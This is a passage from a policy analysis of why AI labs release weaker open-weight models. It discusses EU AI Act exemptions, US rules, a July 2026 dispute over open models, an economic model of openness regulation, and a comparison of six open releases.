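| Documentation for companies building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| A representative in the EU, for foreign developers | Yes | No | Yes |
| A policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A public summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
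| Risk assessment, incident reports and security | Only with systemic risk | No | Yes |

To qualify, a developer has to publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and distribute the model. OpenAI's gpt-oss probably qualifies, but Muse Spark Open probably doesn't because its licence is more restrictive.

The developer also can't make money from the model. Under Recital 103, one of the Act's explanatory notes, that includes charging for technical support or other services related to the model, including those sold through a software platform. This could exclude a company like Alibaba, which charges for hosting its own open models. OpenAI doesn't host gpt-oss, so it gives up nothing by meeting this condition.

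The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, meaning those at least as capable as the most advanced ones. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer can try to persuade the Commission that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also designate a model whose training took fewer operations.

OpenAI reported that training the larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. Each chip performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training, so the run probably took less than 8 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the limit. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is over the limit, so Meta can hardly have released it to benefit from the exemption.

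The EU amended the Act in July 2026 with a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists later deadlines for high-risk systems and a larger enforcement role for the Commission's AI Office among the main changes, but the open-source exemption stayed the same. The limit of 10²⁵ may still change, because LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported in February that the Commission planned to review it that year. A higher limit would let labs give away stronger models without losing the exemption.

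For a large closed lab, the exemption is probably worth little. OpenAI sells closed models in Europe, so it already needs a representative there and staff who can write the documentation. Doing the same work for gpt-oss would add only a modest cost. OpenAI also doesn't seem to have timed the release to suit the Act. Developers had until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market when the duties began on 2 August 2025, but OpenAI released gpt-oss three days after that date and so didn't get the extra two years.

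### American rules

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, has no exemption for open weights. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. Developers must publish a report when they release such a model, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A model as small as gpt-oss needs no such report. In March 2026 the White House proposed that federal law override state AI laws, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), but the proposal had not become law by July.

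The US AI Action Plan, which the White House published on 23 July 2025, encouraged open models but gave them no legal relief. The administration argued that open models had "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in business and research, and that America needed leading ones "founded on American values". The plan let developers decide whether to release weights and proposed easier access to computing power for start-ups and academics. OpenAI released gpt-oss 13 days later and used similar language about democratic AI. The plan may have influenced that language, but OpenAI had already announced in the spring that it would release an open model.

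On 4 August 2026, the Trump administration showed AI companies a voluntary framework for government reviews of advanced models in the 30 days before release. It covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told companies they were considering adding open models.

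In Europe, a lab can lose the exemption by making its open model too capable. The American framework doesn't cover open models, however capable they are, so it mainly rewards a lab for opening its best model, which would otherwise face a review. It gives labs little reason to open weaker models, which would probably escape review even if they stayed closed. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that the government doesn't plan to publish the framework's threshold, so most labs would also find it hard to aim just below it.

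### How a legal definition of "open" affects developers

In *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025), Qiu, Laufer and colleagues found that a rule rewarding openness can change what a developer does with a weak model without changing what it does with a strong one. They analyse a game between a developer, whose model has a given level of performance, and a specialist company that adapts it. A regulator first sets how open a model must be to count as open, and a penalty for models that fall short. The penalty can represent the cost of duties that open models avoid.

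The two companies then agree how to divide the revenue, and the developer chooses its openness, ω. Near 0 the model is closed, and at 1 everything about it is public. Finally, the specialist improves the model's performance to α₁, which also equals the revenue it brings in. The developer's payoff is

(εω + δ(1 − ω))α₁ − α₀ω − *c*α₁(1 − ω) − *p*,

where it pays *p* only if ω is below θ. The developer's share of revenue from a closed model is δ, and ε measures the gain in reputation from an open one. Releasing the model openly costs α₀ω, which includes documenting it and managing safety risks. Running it costs the developer *c*α₁(1 − ω), which falls with openness because users run open models themselves.

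The specialist does best by choosing

α₁ = α₀ + ω[1 − δ(1 − ω) − *c*ω] / 2.

If the model is almost closed, the specialist can hardly improve it. More openness leads to a better product, but the developer gets less of the revenue.

Suppose the law counts a model as open when ω reaches 0.5. Let δ be 0.5, close to the split that Qiu and colleagues find without regulation, and take two of their values for the rest, 0.1 for ε and 0.01 for *c*. A developer with a weak model, whose performance is 0.1, earns 0.049 by keeping it closed. If it opens the model to 0.5, the specialist raises performance to 0.286 and nearly triples its own payoff, but the developer earns only 0.034. The developer therefore opens the model if the penalty is more than 0.015. The same calculation for better models gives:

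| Model's performance, α₀ | Developer's payoff if closed, before any penalty | Payoff if opened to 0.5 | Penalty needed for the developer to open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.049 | 0.034 | 0.015 |
| 0.2 | 0.098 | 0.014 | 0.084 |
| 1.0 | 0.490 | −0.150 | No penalty is enough |

The developer would lose money by opening the strongest model. A small penalty only reduces its profit, and a penalty above 0.49 makes it withdraw the model from the market. Qiu and colleagues also let the two companies adjust their agreement to the regulation. If the developer could keep all the revenue from the closed part of the model, it would earn 0.11 by opening the strongest model, but would still open it only if the penalty were above about 0.88.

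Qiu and colleagues' formula for the required penalty, *p* = θ(δ + α₀/α₁ − ε − *c*)α₁, gives higher values than the table, such as 0.106 for the weakest model. The formula treats the finished product as equally good whether or not the developer opens its model, while the table includes the specialist's improvements. In both, the penalty must be higher if the law requires more openness, and can be lower if openness improves the developer's reputation more.

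The game gives each developer one model, but a lab could make this calculation for every model it owns. A modest penalty would then lead it to open the weak ones and keep the strong ones closed. The AI Act adds to this effect, because opening a model with systemic risk doesn't free the developer from any duties. But Qiu and colleagues find that developers generally prefer to close better models even without regulation, citing Google's weaker open models as an example. Labs that were only protecting their sales would produce the same pattern, so it doesn't show that the law influenced them.

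### The dispute of July 2026

In mid-July 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3, giving anyone free access to a model close to the best American ones. On 20 July, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that this had revived talk in the US government of restricting Chinese models. A year earlier, officials had considered putting Chinese labs on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, which would effectively have required Americans to get a licence to access the labs' models. They had also considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if the companies guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Colleagues who worried about stifling innovation had blocked these plans, but some of them had since left.

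David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, wrote on 19 July that the leading closed labs, "already a duopoly in terms of AI model revenue", wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competition. A source close to the administration told Axios that leading labs or their allies approached the administration every three to five months with an idea for banning open models.

The Information also reported lobbying by OpenAI and Anthropic, which wanted government reviews to cover competitors such as Meta and SpaceXAI and were raising alarms about Chinese open models. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarised New York Times reporting that both labs were pushing for restrictions on Chinese rivals on national security grounds. In *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, OpenAI told Axios that Chinese progress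 was "not an argument against openness" but showed the need for a national framework to evaluate new models.

Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that by 24 July the administration was defending open models while accusing Chinese companies of theft. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, called legitimate distillation a vital part of open innovation, but officials accused Moonshot of using distillation to copy Anthropic's Fable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and Entity List designations for companies that did this covertly and on an industrial scale. On 23 July, British and American government evaluators had reported that Kimi K3's cyber capabilities were significantly below those of other frontier models.

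The industry replied on 24 July, when Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, shared the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which is also on Microsoft's website. The signatories argued that open weights spread AI through the economy, strengthen competition and help defenders against cyberattacks. They acknowledged that developers lose control of weights once they release them, but asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also defended distillation as a widely used technique and wanted governments to address unlawful copying through targeted measures.

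That afternoon the letter had 25 signatories, which did not include OpenAI, Google or Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend of 25 and 26 July. They may have signed slightly earlier, because MLex's *US technology companies defend open-source AI models* (2026), timed at 23:41 GMT on 24 July, already names both. By 2 August the letter had 235 signatories (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*), but Anthropic had still not signed.

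Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied in a statement on 27 July that the company had ever sought a ban on open-weight models. Support for a ban was already falling in Washington. The Decoder reports that the administration backed off after the industry protested and turned to making American models more competitive. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026), the administration had put no Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation as of mid-October.

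### What Anthropic asked for

In his statement on Anthropic's website, Amodei called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His main worry was that an authoritarian government might build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. That danger would be the same whether or not the government published the weights. He also worried that criminals or terrorists might use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thought open weights could add to this risk but saw no point in banning American businesses from using them, because legitimate businesses are unlikely to carry out such attacks.

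He proposed keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, acting against industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had also proposed testing models before release, through an industry-funded standards body, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026).

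Amodei agreed with much of the industry letter but rejected its claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He argued that an attacker with a sufficiently capable model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. He wanted tests to settle such questions. The signatories' best evidence came from computer security, where defenders can sometimes repair a fault within hours. For example, an open model helped Hugging Face after the July break-in. Evidence from one of these fields doesn't show whether attackers or defenders would benefit more in the other.

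### Protecting the public or protecting sales

Sacks's suspicion is reasonable. Kimi K3 threatened Anthropic's and OpenAI's sales while both were preparing to go public. Anthropic would benefit commercially if chip controls slowed its Chinese rivals or if those rivals could no longer copy its models. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official whom The Decoder quotes from the New York Times, thought the dispute was mostly about money and market power, with security added on.

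But a company that only wanted to protect its sales should have welcomed a ban on American businesses using Chinese models. Amodei publicly rejected one, writing that it would protect American AI companies from competition without making anyone safer. Anthropic could still lobby for such a ban in private, but his statement would make that embarrassing. The press reports and his denial may both be accurate, since the "restrictions" in The Decoder's summary could be the ones on chips and distillation that he openly supports.

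Mandatory testing is harder to judge. A rule that treats open and closed models alike could still block more open models than closed ones. If tests showed that a closed model could help someone make a biological weapon, its owner could block requests for that help and watch for suspicious users. The developer of an open model couldn't rely on either safeguard and might have to withhold the weights. That would be justified if the danger is real, but if regulators set the threshold so low that harmless models fail, the rule would protect closed labs from competitors. It would help to know what level of danger Anthropic thinks should stop a release, and whether it would accept an open rival to its own products that passed the test.

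Anthropic has also supported rules that would cost it money. Axios reported that it endorsed a version of a Massachusetts bill with independent testing every six months and civil penalties, while OpenAI endorsed a weaker version. This counts somewhat against Sacks's view, though a rich company can afford such tests more easily than a small rival.

Lobbying totals don't show what the labs asked for on open weights. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.97 million on federal lobbying and OpenAI spent $1.2 million, both company records, according to Quartz (2026). Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards among the subjects Anthropic's lobbyists concentrated on.

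The letter's supporters also had commercial interests. In *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, Forlini (2026) mentions Nvidia's chip sales and notes that companies such as Replit benefit when the models they build on are cheap. She suggests that OpenAI feared government control over which models a company could offer. In June the administration had effectively forced Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market, and OpenAI had to work closely with officials before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI may therefore have signed the letter against restrictions for reasons that had little to do with its own open models.

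### Whether a weak open model buys credibility

A lab that wants limits on strong open models may be more credible if it releases weaker ones. OpenAI, for example, can cite gpt-oss as evidence that it objects to a particular danger and not to openness. This could help with the Trump administration, which seems more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of Chinese competition, according to Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

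The July dispute allows a rough comparison between OpenAI and Anthropic, which reportedly lobbied for similar things, though only OpenAI had published an open model. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* describes Anthropic as the most isolated AI leader, while OpenAI joined the letter's supporters without giving up its call for a national framework. This suggests that gpt-oss may have helped OpenAI's political standing.

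There are simpler explanations, however. Anthropic stood out because it refused to sign, and a company didn't need an open model to sign. DoorDash, Spotify and Uber all did. Anthropic had also quarrelled with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, and was more openly confrontational than OpenAI. Sacks's attack on the "duopoly" covered both labs, so releasing gpt-oss didn't spare OpenAI, even though a weak open model should be a defence against that accusation. By then gpt-oss was almost a year old and far behind the best free models, which may have weakened that defence.

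The best evidence would be internal messages from before a release that showed executives choosing a model's size or release date with officials in mind. Records of meetings could show whether lobbyists mentioned the open model and whether it changed anyone's view. Researchers could also run an experiment in which legislative staff all read the same proposal for testing powerful open models, from a lab that sells closed ones, and half are also told that the lab publishes a weaker open model. If that half trusted the proposal more, a sub-frontier release would have some political value. The researchers could also vary the open model's quality to find out how weak it could be before it stopped helping.

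### What the political motive predicts

A lab that publishes models for political reasons should release them around important policy events, such as votes on new rules or the publication of a government plan. The model should be good enough for officials to notice but stay below any level that brings extra regulation.

Policy events are so common that a release soon after one may be a coincidence. If there is one important event a month, and a release counts as political when it comes within two weeks afterwards, about 46% of releases would qualify even if labs chose their dates at random. The 13-day gap between the Action Plan and gpt-oss is therefore weak evidence of political timing, as is Meta's return to open weights within weeks of the July 2026 letter. A fair test would be to list the events in advance and look for releases that a lab had brought forward or delayed to fit them.

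How good the model has to be depends on what the lab wants from officials. American companies often say the country needs open models to compete with China, and supporters of this argument fear that developers around the world will otherwise build on Chinese technology. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that people will adopt the best models whatever country they come from. If so, a lab that wanted to win those users would have to release something about as good as Kimi K3. But to get credit in Washington, it may only need to beat other American open models, as Meta claimed to do with Muse Spark Open.

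A lab that wants both political credit and Europe's lighter rules may find the two harder to combine as open models improve. In August 2025, OpenAI released a model that impressed many American developers and was trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations. If the best American open models soon need more than that, a lab will have to train more efficiently, accept the extra European duties or release a model too weak to impress developers. A large lab would probably accept the duties, because the exemption saves it so little.

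## What actual releases show about where labs stop

The motives described so far predict different stopping points. A lab protecting its sales should stop near the best rival open model, a company that sells chips or cloud computing should release its best model, and a lab that wants a reputation should go slightly beyond its open rivals. There have been so few sub-frontier releases that most of the important ones fit in one table.

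### Six releases compared

The table compares six open-weight models from OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and xAI with their labs' frontier models. It gives the gap in points where one index or test covers both models. Otherwise it gives the difference in size or age, which is only a rough guide to capability.

| Model and date | Parameters | Hardware that can hold it | Licence and input | Company's best closed model that day | Best rival open model that day |
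|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, 5 August 2025 | 117 billion | One 80 GB chip | Apache 2.0; text | o3, 6.5 points ahead | Qwen3-235B Thinking, 5.0 points ahead |
| Grok 2.5, 23 August 2025 | About 270 billion | Eight chips with more than 40 GB each | xAI's own; text | Grok 4, two generations ahead | Qwen3-235B Thinking, 11 months newer |
| Gemma 4 31B, April 2026 | 31 billion | One 80 GB chip | Apache 2.0; text and images | Gemini 3.1 Pro, size undisclosed | Probably GLM-5, much larger |
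| Muse Glimmer, 10 August 2026 | 30 billion | One 80 GB chip, or a consumer graphics card if compressed | Apache 2.0; text, images and video | Muse Spark 1.2, 27 times larger | Kimi K3, 93 times larger |
| Muse Spark Open, 15 October 2026 | 816 billion | Two Mac Studio computers with 512 GB each | Meta's own; text and images | Muse Wonder, three days old | GLM 5.3, 12.9 points ahead |
| Ergo, 1 December 2026 | 1.1 trillion | At least eight 80 GB chips | Amazon's own; text | Possibly none | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 9 points ahead |

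The points come from Epoch's index for gpt-oss, a coding test called DeepSWE for Muse Spark Open, and the Artificial Analysis index for Ergo, so they can't be compared across rows.

Ergo may be Amazon's best model rather than a release below its own frontier. In its announcement, Amazon (2026) compares Ergo with closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic but with none of its own. KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026) reports that Peter DeSantis, who runs Amazon's work on AI models, admits that Ergo trails the best closed models. If Amazon has nothing stronger, that gap reflects the limits of what Amazon could build rather than a decision to hold back a better model.

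The size of a gap also depends heavily on the test. In Amazon's results, Ergo scored 74.2 on DeepSWE, three points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On Terminal-Bench Science, a test of scientific work, it scored 21.3, compared with 67.9 for GPT-6 Astra. A customer with ordinary coding work might therefore see Ergo as a replacement for a frontier model, while a research laboratory would not.

How Ergo compares with rival models also depends on the test. Ergo beat Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on all three of Amazon's private tests but on only one of the nine public ones. Amazon argues that its private tests are more objective because it kept their data out of training. That protects against a model having seen the answers, but Amazon drew the tasks from its own businesses, so they may resemble the work it designed Ergo to do.

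### How companies limit a release

Most of these models trail the frontier partly because they are small. OpenAI and Meta chose sizes that fit particular hardware. The larger gpt-oss model would need about 234 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per parameter. OpenAI stored most of the parameters in about four bits each, so the model fits on one 80-gigabyte chip, and the smaller gpt-oss model needs only 16 gigabytes. Muse Glimmer would normally need about 55 gigabytes, but Meta used similar means to get it below 20, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-weights Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026).

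A hardware limit stops developers from improving a model in the simplest way, by making it bigger. Models within the limit can still become more capable, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same number of parameters.

In the summer of 2026, RedMonk observed that American open models were generally small enough to run on local hardware, while Chinese ones usually had 70 billion parameters or more. Muse Spark Open and Ergo have since broken that pattern. Meta says people can run Spark Open at home, but that takes two Mac Studios with a lot of memory, which is not ordinary home equipment. The smallest version of Ergo is a 626-gigabyte file, according to TrustList's *Ergo*, so eight 80-gigabyte chips could hold it but would have almost no memory left to run it.

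Some releases lack abilities that customers may want. Neither gpt-oss nor Ergo can read images, so they can't do jobs such as checking scanned forms or operating a program by looking at the screen. OpenAI sent developers who needed images to its paid models. Amazon's announcement gives no sign of a similar plan, and Amazon may not have finished that part of Ergo.

A company can also wait until it has something better to sell. Grok 2.5 was xAI's best model a year before the company released its weights. RedMonk found that Chinese developers typically published weights 10 to 14 days after announcing a model, while American developers often took 100 days or more, if they published them at all. Meta took 96 days with Llama 3.1 and never released Behemoth, a larger Llama model.

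Licences seem to get stricter as models get larger. The three models in the table with fewer than 120 billion parameters use Apache 2.0, and the three larger ones use licences written by their owners. Grok 2.5's licence, for example, forbids using it to train other general-purpose models. According to RedMonk, Alibaba released a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.8-Max under Apache 2.0 and the 2.4-trillion-parameter version under a commercially restrictive licence. But DeepSeek uses the permissive MIT licence for very large models, so this isn't a general rule.

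These limits appear to substitute for one another. Meta put few conditions on Glimmer, which was small, and published it before Muse Spark 1.2. Muse Spark Open was a full-size model that could read images, but it came out late and under a stricter licence. Any of these limits may be enough for a company, as long as the free model can't fully replace the paid one. The same choices would also make sense for other reasons. For example, a lab has less reason to worry about who hosts a model that fits on a laptop.

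### Do releases follow rival open models?

Every model in the table trailed the best open rival of its day, but this is weak evidence that labs were protecting their sales. A model built for one chip will nearly always trail a model 50 or 100 times larger, whatever its developer's motive.

Comparing models of similar size is more informative. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) lists results on 22 capability tests for Glimmer, Gemma 4 31B and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B. Glimmer beat Qwen on 12 and Gemma on 19. Gemma, the oldest of the three, beat Qwen on only four. OpenAI likewise said that gpt-oss outperformed open models of similar size on reasoning. Meta and OpenAI therefore seem to have aimed to match or slightly beat the best open model in a size class. A lab could choose that level to earn a good reputation among developers or to protect its sales.

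How a company responds when free rivals improve can help separate these motives. Meta's treatment of Muse Spark is the clearest example. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* reports that the first version was among the five highest-scoring models on the Artificial Analysis index when it launched in April 2026. Meta kept it closed and, as RedMonk recounts, described it as "not suitable for open sourcing". Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-July, and on 10 August Meta promised to publish a later version, Muse Spark 1.2.

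By the time Meta published those weights in October, Spark 1.2 was no threat to anyone selling a better model, because it scored below Z.ai's free GLM 5.3 on all 12 tests in Amazon's announcement. The timing fits a lab protecting its sales, which would keep a model closed while it was ahead of the free ones and release it once they had overtaken it. But Meta also gave the model extra safety training before publishing it, and that may have removed whatever had made the first version unsuitable for release.

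OpenAI has not followed its rivals in this way. The best free models improved greatly between August 2025 and December 2026, so OpenAI could have published a much stronger model than gpt-oss without losing many more sales. Its decision not to is still consistent with wanting to protect sales, because that motive gives a lab no reason to release a stronger model. The decision suggests that OpenAI didn't expect a second release to bring it much benefit.

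### Product launches and policy dates

Two of the six releases came within three days of a stronger closed model from the same company. OpenAI released gpt-oss two days before GPT-5, and Meta released Muse Spark Open three days after Muse Wonder. AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* (2026) reports that Meta said the open model fell short of Wonder. xAI released Grok 2.5 about six weeks after Grok 4.

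A lab has good reason to release an open model just before or after a stronger paid one. Customers who compare the two will see what they would gain by paying, and the lab avoids a period in which its free model is nearly as good as anything it sells.

The timing is less surprising the more often a company launches models. If a company had one major launch a year, a release on a random date would have about a 2% chance of falling within three days of it. But Meta released Muse Spark, three updates to it and Muse Wonder in about six months, which raises the chance to nearly 20%. OpenAI now launches models even more often. Its list of releases shows new GPT-6 language models on three dates between 22 September and 4 November 2026, and about two-thirds of the days in that period were within a week of one of those dates. The release of gpt-oss close to GPT-5 is the more convincing of the two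 cases, because OpenAI's major launches were rare at the time.

The dates of policy events explain less about these releases. Amazon announced Ergo at re:Invent, its annual cloud conference, where it would expect to reach customers more than officials. Meta released Glimmer 17 days after the industry's open letter of July 2026 and less than a month after Kimi K3 came out, so it could have been responding to either.

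State of AI's *Open Models Are Now Geopolitics* proposes a stricter test of political motives. It predicts that a major lab will return to open models to win over the US administration. A release counts only if it is at or near the frontier and the lab explicitly presents it as a matter of American competitiveness or policy. gpt-oss was not capable enough to count. Muse Spark Open comes closer, since Zuckerberg had argued that America needed open models to compete with China's. But it scored 11.1 on FrontierSWE, a coding test, while GPT-6 Astra scored 65.5, so it was not near the frontier either.

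OpenAI, Meta and Amazon all emphasised that their models were American. Meta called Muse Spark Open the most capable US open-weight model, and 47 days later Amazon made a similar claim for Ergo, which beat Meta's model on 11 of the 12 tests in Amazon's announcement. The companies may have been appealing to Washington, but they could equally have been appealing to customers. Amazon said customers had asked it for an open-weight model from a US provider (Mzekandaba, 2026, *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo*). A bank that won't use Chinese models will compare only American ones, so a company can win its business without matching Kimi.

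### Amazon's chips and cloud

Ergo best fits the complement motive. Amazon rents out computers and designs its own Trainium AI chips, so it can profit when more people run a free model. It sells Ergo through Bedrock, its service for running AI models, at $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens. Millward (2026), in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*, reports that the standard version produces more than 400 tokens a second. A faster mode using Amazon's new Trainium3SR chip reaches 2,200.

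Anyone can download the weights, but other hosts may not be able to run them as quickly. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that Amazon had optimised the model for its own chips and that it was unclear how easily customers could at first run it elsewhere. This gives Amazon a way to earn money from hosting even when other companies offer the same model. DeSantis also said that Amazon would optimise its partners' models for the new chip, which suggests the company wants people to use its hardware whichever model they choose.

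Google also has its own chips and a cloud business, yet it publishes the small Gemma models and keeps Gemini closed. The complement motive alone can't explain why the two companies differ. The most likely explanation is that Google has more model sales to lose. It sells Gemini, one of the strongest model families, while Amazon seems to have had no comparable model of its own for Ergo to take sales from. In the earlier example of a lab that also sold chips, the most profitable choice was either to match the best free rival or to publish the lab's best model. Amazon may have chosen the second because it had so few model sales to protect.

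If this is right, Amazon's policy should change once it has a model that customers will pay frontier prices for, because it will then have the same reason as Google to keep that model closed. If Amazon published the model anyway, that would be much stronger evidence for the complement motive than Ergo is.

### No successor to gpt-oss

OpenAI does not appear to have published a general-purpose successor to gpt-oss in the 16 months since its release. None of the models in OpenAI's list of releases from late September to early November 2026 has open weights. *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (25 August 2026) shows that OpenAI was still using gpt-oss-120b to test its own new chip.

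OpenAI doesn't seem to have given a reason. Altman still says he supports open models. *Altman深度访谈* (赵) summarises an October 2026 Vanity Fair interview in which he predicted that open models would cause a "tsunami" of cybersecurity problems, but argued that society should accept some serious incidents in return for wide access to AI. He also said that OpenAI had paused the release of a closed model, Astra 6.1, because it failed the company's safety standards. He said a lab could reasonably have released a model that might be slightly unsafe a year before the interview, because nothing very bad would have happened.

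OpenAI's growing caution might explain why it hasn't released an open-weight model close to GPT-6, but it is a less convincing reason for not releasing one at the level of GLM 5.3, which anyone can already download. A commercial explanation is that OpenAI now prefers to sell models it might otherwise have given away. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* describes two cheaper models trained with methods similar to those behind GPT-6 Astra. The customers for Sol and Luna are people who want a good model for routine work, and they are also the people most likely to use a new gpt-oss.

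OpenAI has not released a successor to gpt-oss, which counts against several motives for the original release. If OpenAI had wanted to keep developers on its own models, it should have given gpt-oss users a newer one. If it had wanted a lasting reputation for open models, it should have responded when rivals overtook it. And if it had wanted political credit, July 2026 would have been a good time to release another American open model, because Washington was alarmed about Kimi K3, but OpenAI signed a letter instead.

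OpenAI may have released gpt-oss for a purpose that one release could serve, such as answering the criticism that Altman had accepted in January 2025. Fortune (2025) linked his acceptance of the criticism to the success of DeepSeek's open models, and two months later he began hinting at open models from OpenAI. Or OpenAI may have expected continuing benefits from gpt-oss and been disappointed, but nothing it has published shows this.

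### OpenAI's 2022 plan

In an email to OpenAI's board on 1 October 2022, Altman said he wanted to release a weaker open model before Stability, a competing AI company, or anyone else did. The model would be about as capable as GPT-3 and run on consumer hardware. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". Willison (2026) quotes the email, which became public in Musk's lawsuit against Altman.

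None of the five motives quite covers this. The closest is giving away a mid-tier model so that rivals can't charge for theirs, but Altman was thinking about companies that had not yet entered the market. A start-up will find it harder to persuade investors to fund a new model if a good free one already exists. To discourage such companies, OpenAI would only have needed to match what they were likely to release, which explains why a model at the level of GPT-3, then more than two years old, would have been enough.

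Altman wrote the email privately to people he had to persuade, so it is probably better evidence of his reasoning than a press release would be, but it is still weak evidence about gpt-oss. OpenAI didn't carry out the 2022 plan, and gpt-oss was its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. By August 2025, companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek had already published strong models, so OpenAI could no longer prevent such releases by moving first. It might still have hoped to hinder American start-ups that planned to build open models. If so, it didn't stop Reflection, which raised $2 billion two months after gpt-oss's release, according to State of AI.

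### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic both earn much of their money by selling access to closed models, yet only OpenAI has released an open-weight model. The need to protect sales can't explain this difference by itself, because either company should lose little revenue by releasing a model weaker than the best free one from a competitor.

OpenAI's record on open weights is also closer to Anthropic's than it looks. OpenAI published no open-weight language model for more than five years before gpt-oss, and it seems to have published no general-purpose one since. The two companies have therefore behaved the same way for most of Anthropic's existence. They differ by one release, in August 2025, when OpenAI faced criticism for abandoning the openness its name still implied. Anthropic had never promised to publish its models and had long warned about the risks of doing so.

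Anthropic's concern about danger would explain why it doesn't publish a strong model, but not why it doesn't publish a weak one, since Amodei has called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. It may think the benefit is too small to justify the work, worry that a weak model would harm its reputation, or want to avoid giving competitors anything to learn from. A company that saw no commercial gain in publishing even a harmless model would do the same, but that doesn't make Anthropic's safety concerns insincere.

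### Mistral's Large 4

The French company Mistral published the weights of Large 4, a model with about a trillion parameters, in October 2026. The release gave away less than the model's size suggests, because a better free model was already available. GLM 5.3 had been free since August, and it beats Large 4 on 11 of 12 tests in Amazon's announcement. Mistral was therefore less generous than it looks beside OpenAI and Google, which had held back their best models.

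A single rule could therefore explain both Mistral's policy and those of its larger rivals. If every lab publishes models up to the level of the best freely available rival model and keeps anything better closed, Mistral can publish its largest model, while OpenAI has to hold back GPT-6 Astra. Their policies would then differ because of the quality of their best models rather than their attitudes to openness.

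Mistral's release also fits the idea that a company behind the leaders has more reputation to gain by opening its models. Seeking reputation and protecting sales would lead to different choices only if Mistral built a model clearly better than any free one. If it mainly wanted reputation, it would be tempted to publish that model, whereas to protect sales it would keep the model closed, at least until a free rival caught up.

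### What six cases can't settle

The table has only six rows and five companies, with two rows for Meta. The releases also aren't independent, because all the companies were watching the same Chinese competitors and the same officials in Washington. With so few cases, someone who already favours one motive can usually find a release that fits it.

The table also contains only models that companies published. Their decisions not to publish would be just as informative, but outsiders rarely learn about them. Behemoth is an exception because Meta had announced it. If OpenAI trained a successor to gpt-oss and then withheld it, the reason would reveal more about OpenAI's threshold than another release would.

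Some motives lead to the same choices. A lab will publish a small model if it wants the model to run on the single chip its users have, or if it wants to keep the free model weak. Releasing the best American open model can help a company with both officials and customers. Recruiting is even harder to detect as a motive, because a model's size, licence and release date don't show whether its developer hoped to impress researchers.

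Commercial caution and caution about danger are the hardest motives to tell apart, because both lead a lab to hold back its strongest model and release weaker ones late. Most of the limits in the table would serve either purpose. Licence fees are an exception, since charging large hosts does little to stop an attacker who has downloaded the weights. Another is leaving image input out of a harmless model so that customers pay for it elsewhere, which a lab worried only about danger would have no reason to do.

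## What safety policies require before weights are published

A lab that keeps a model closed because it is dangerous should be able to name the rule or test result behind the decision. Several labs have published safety frameworks, which are policies that set out the safeguards a model needs once it reaches a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon.

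*Beyond the Binary* (2026) compared practices in several jurisdictions and found that developers differ widely and have no commonly adopted standard for when to release an advanced model openly. Meta and OpenAI are useful to compare because both have published weights and explained how their testing accounts for people who modify them.

### Meta's risk levels

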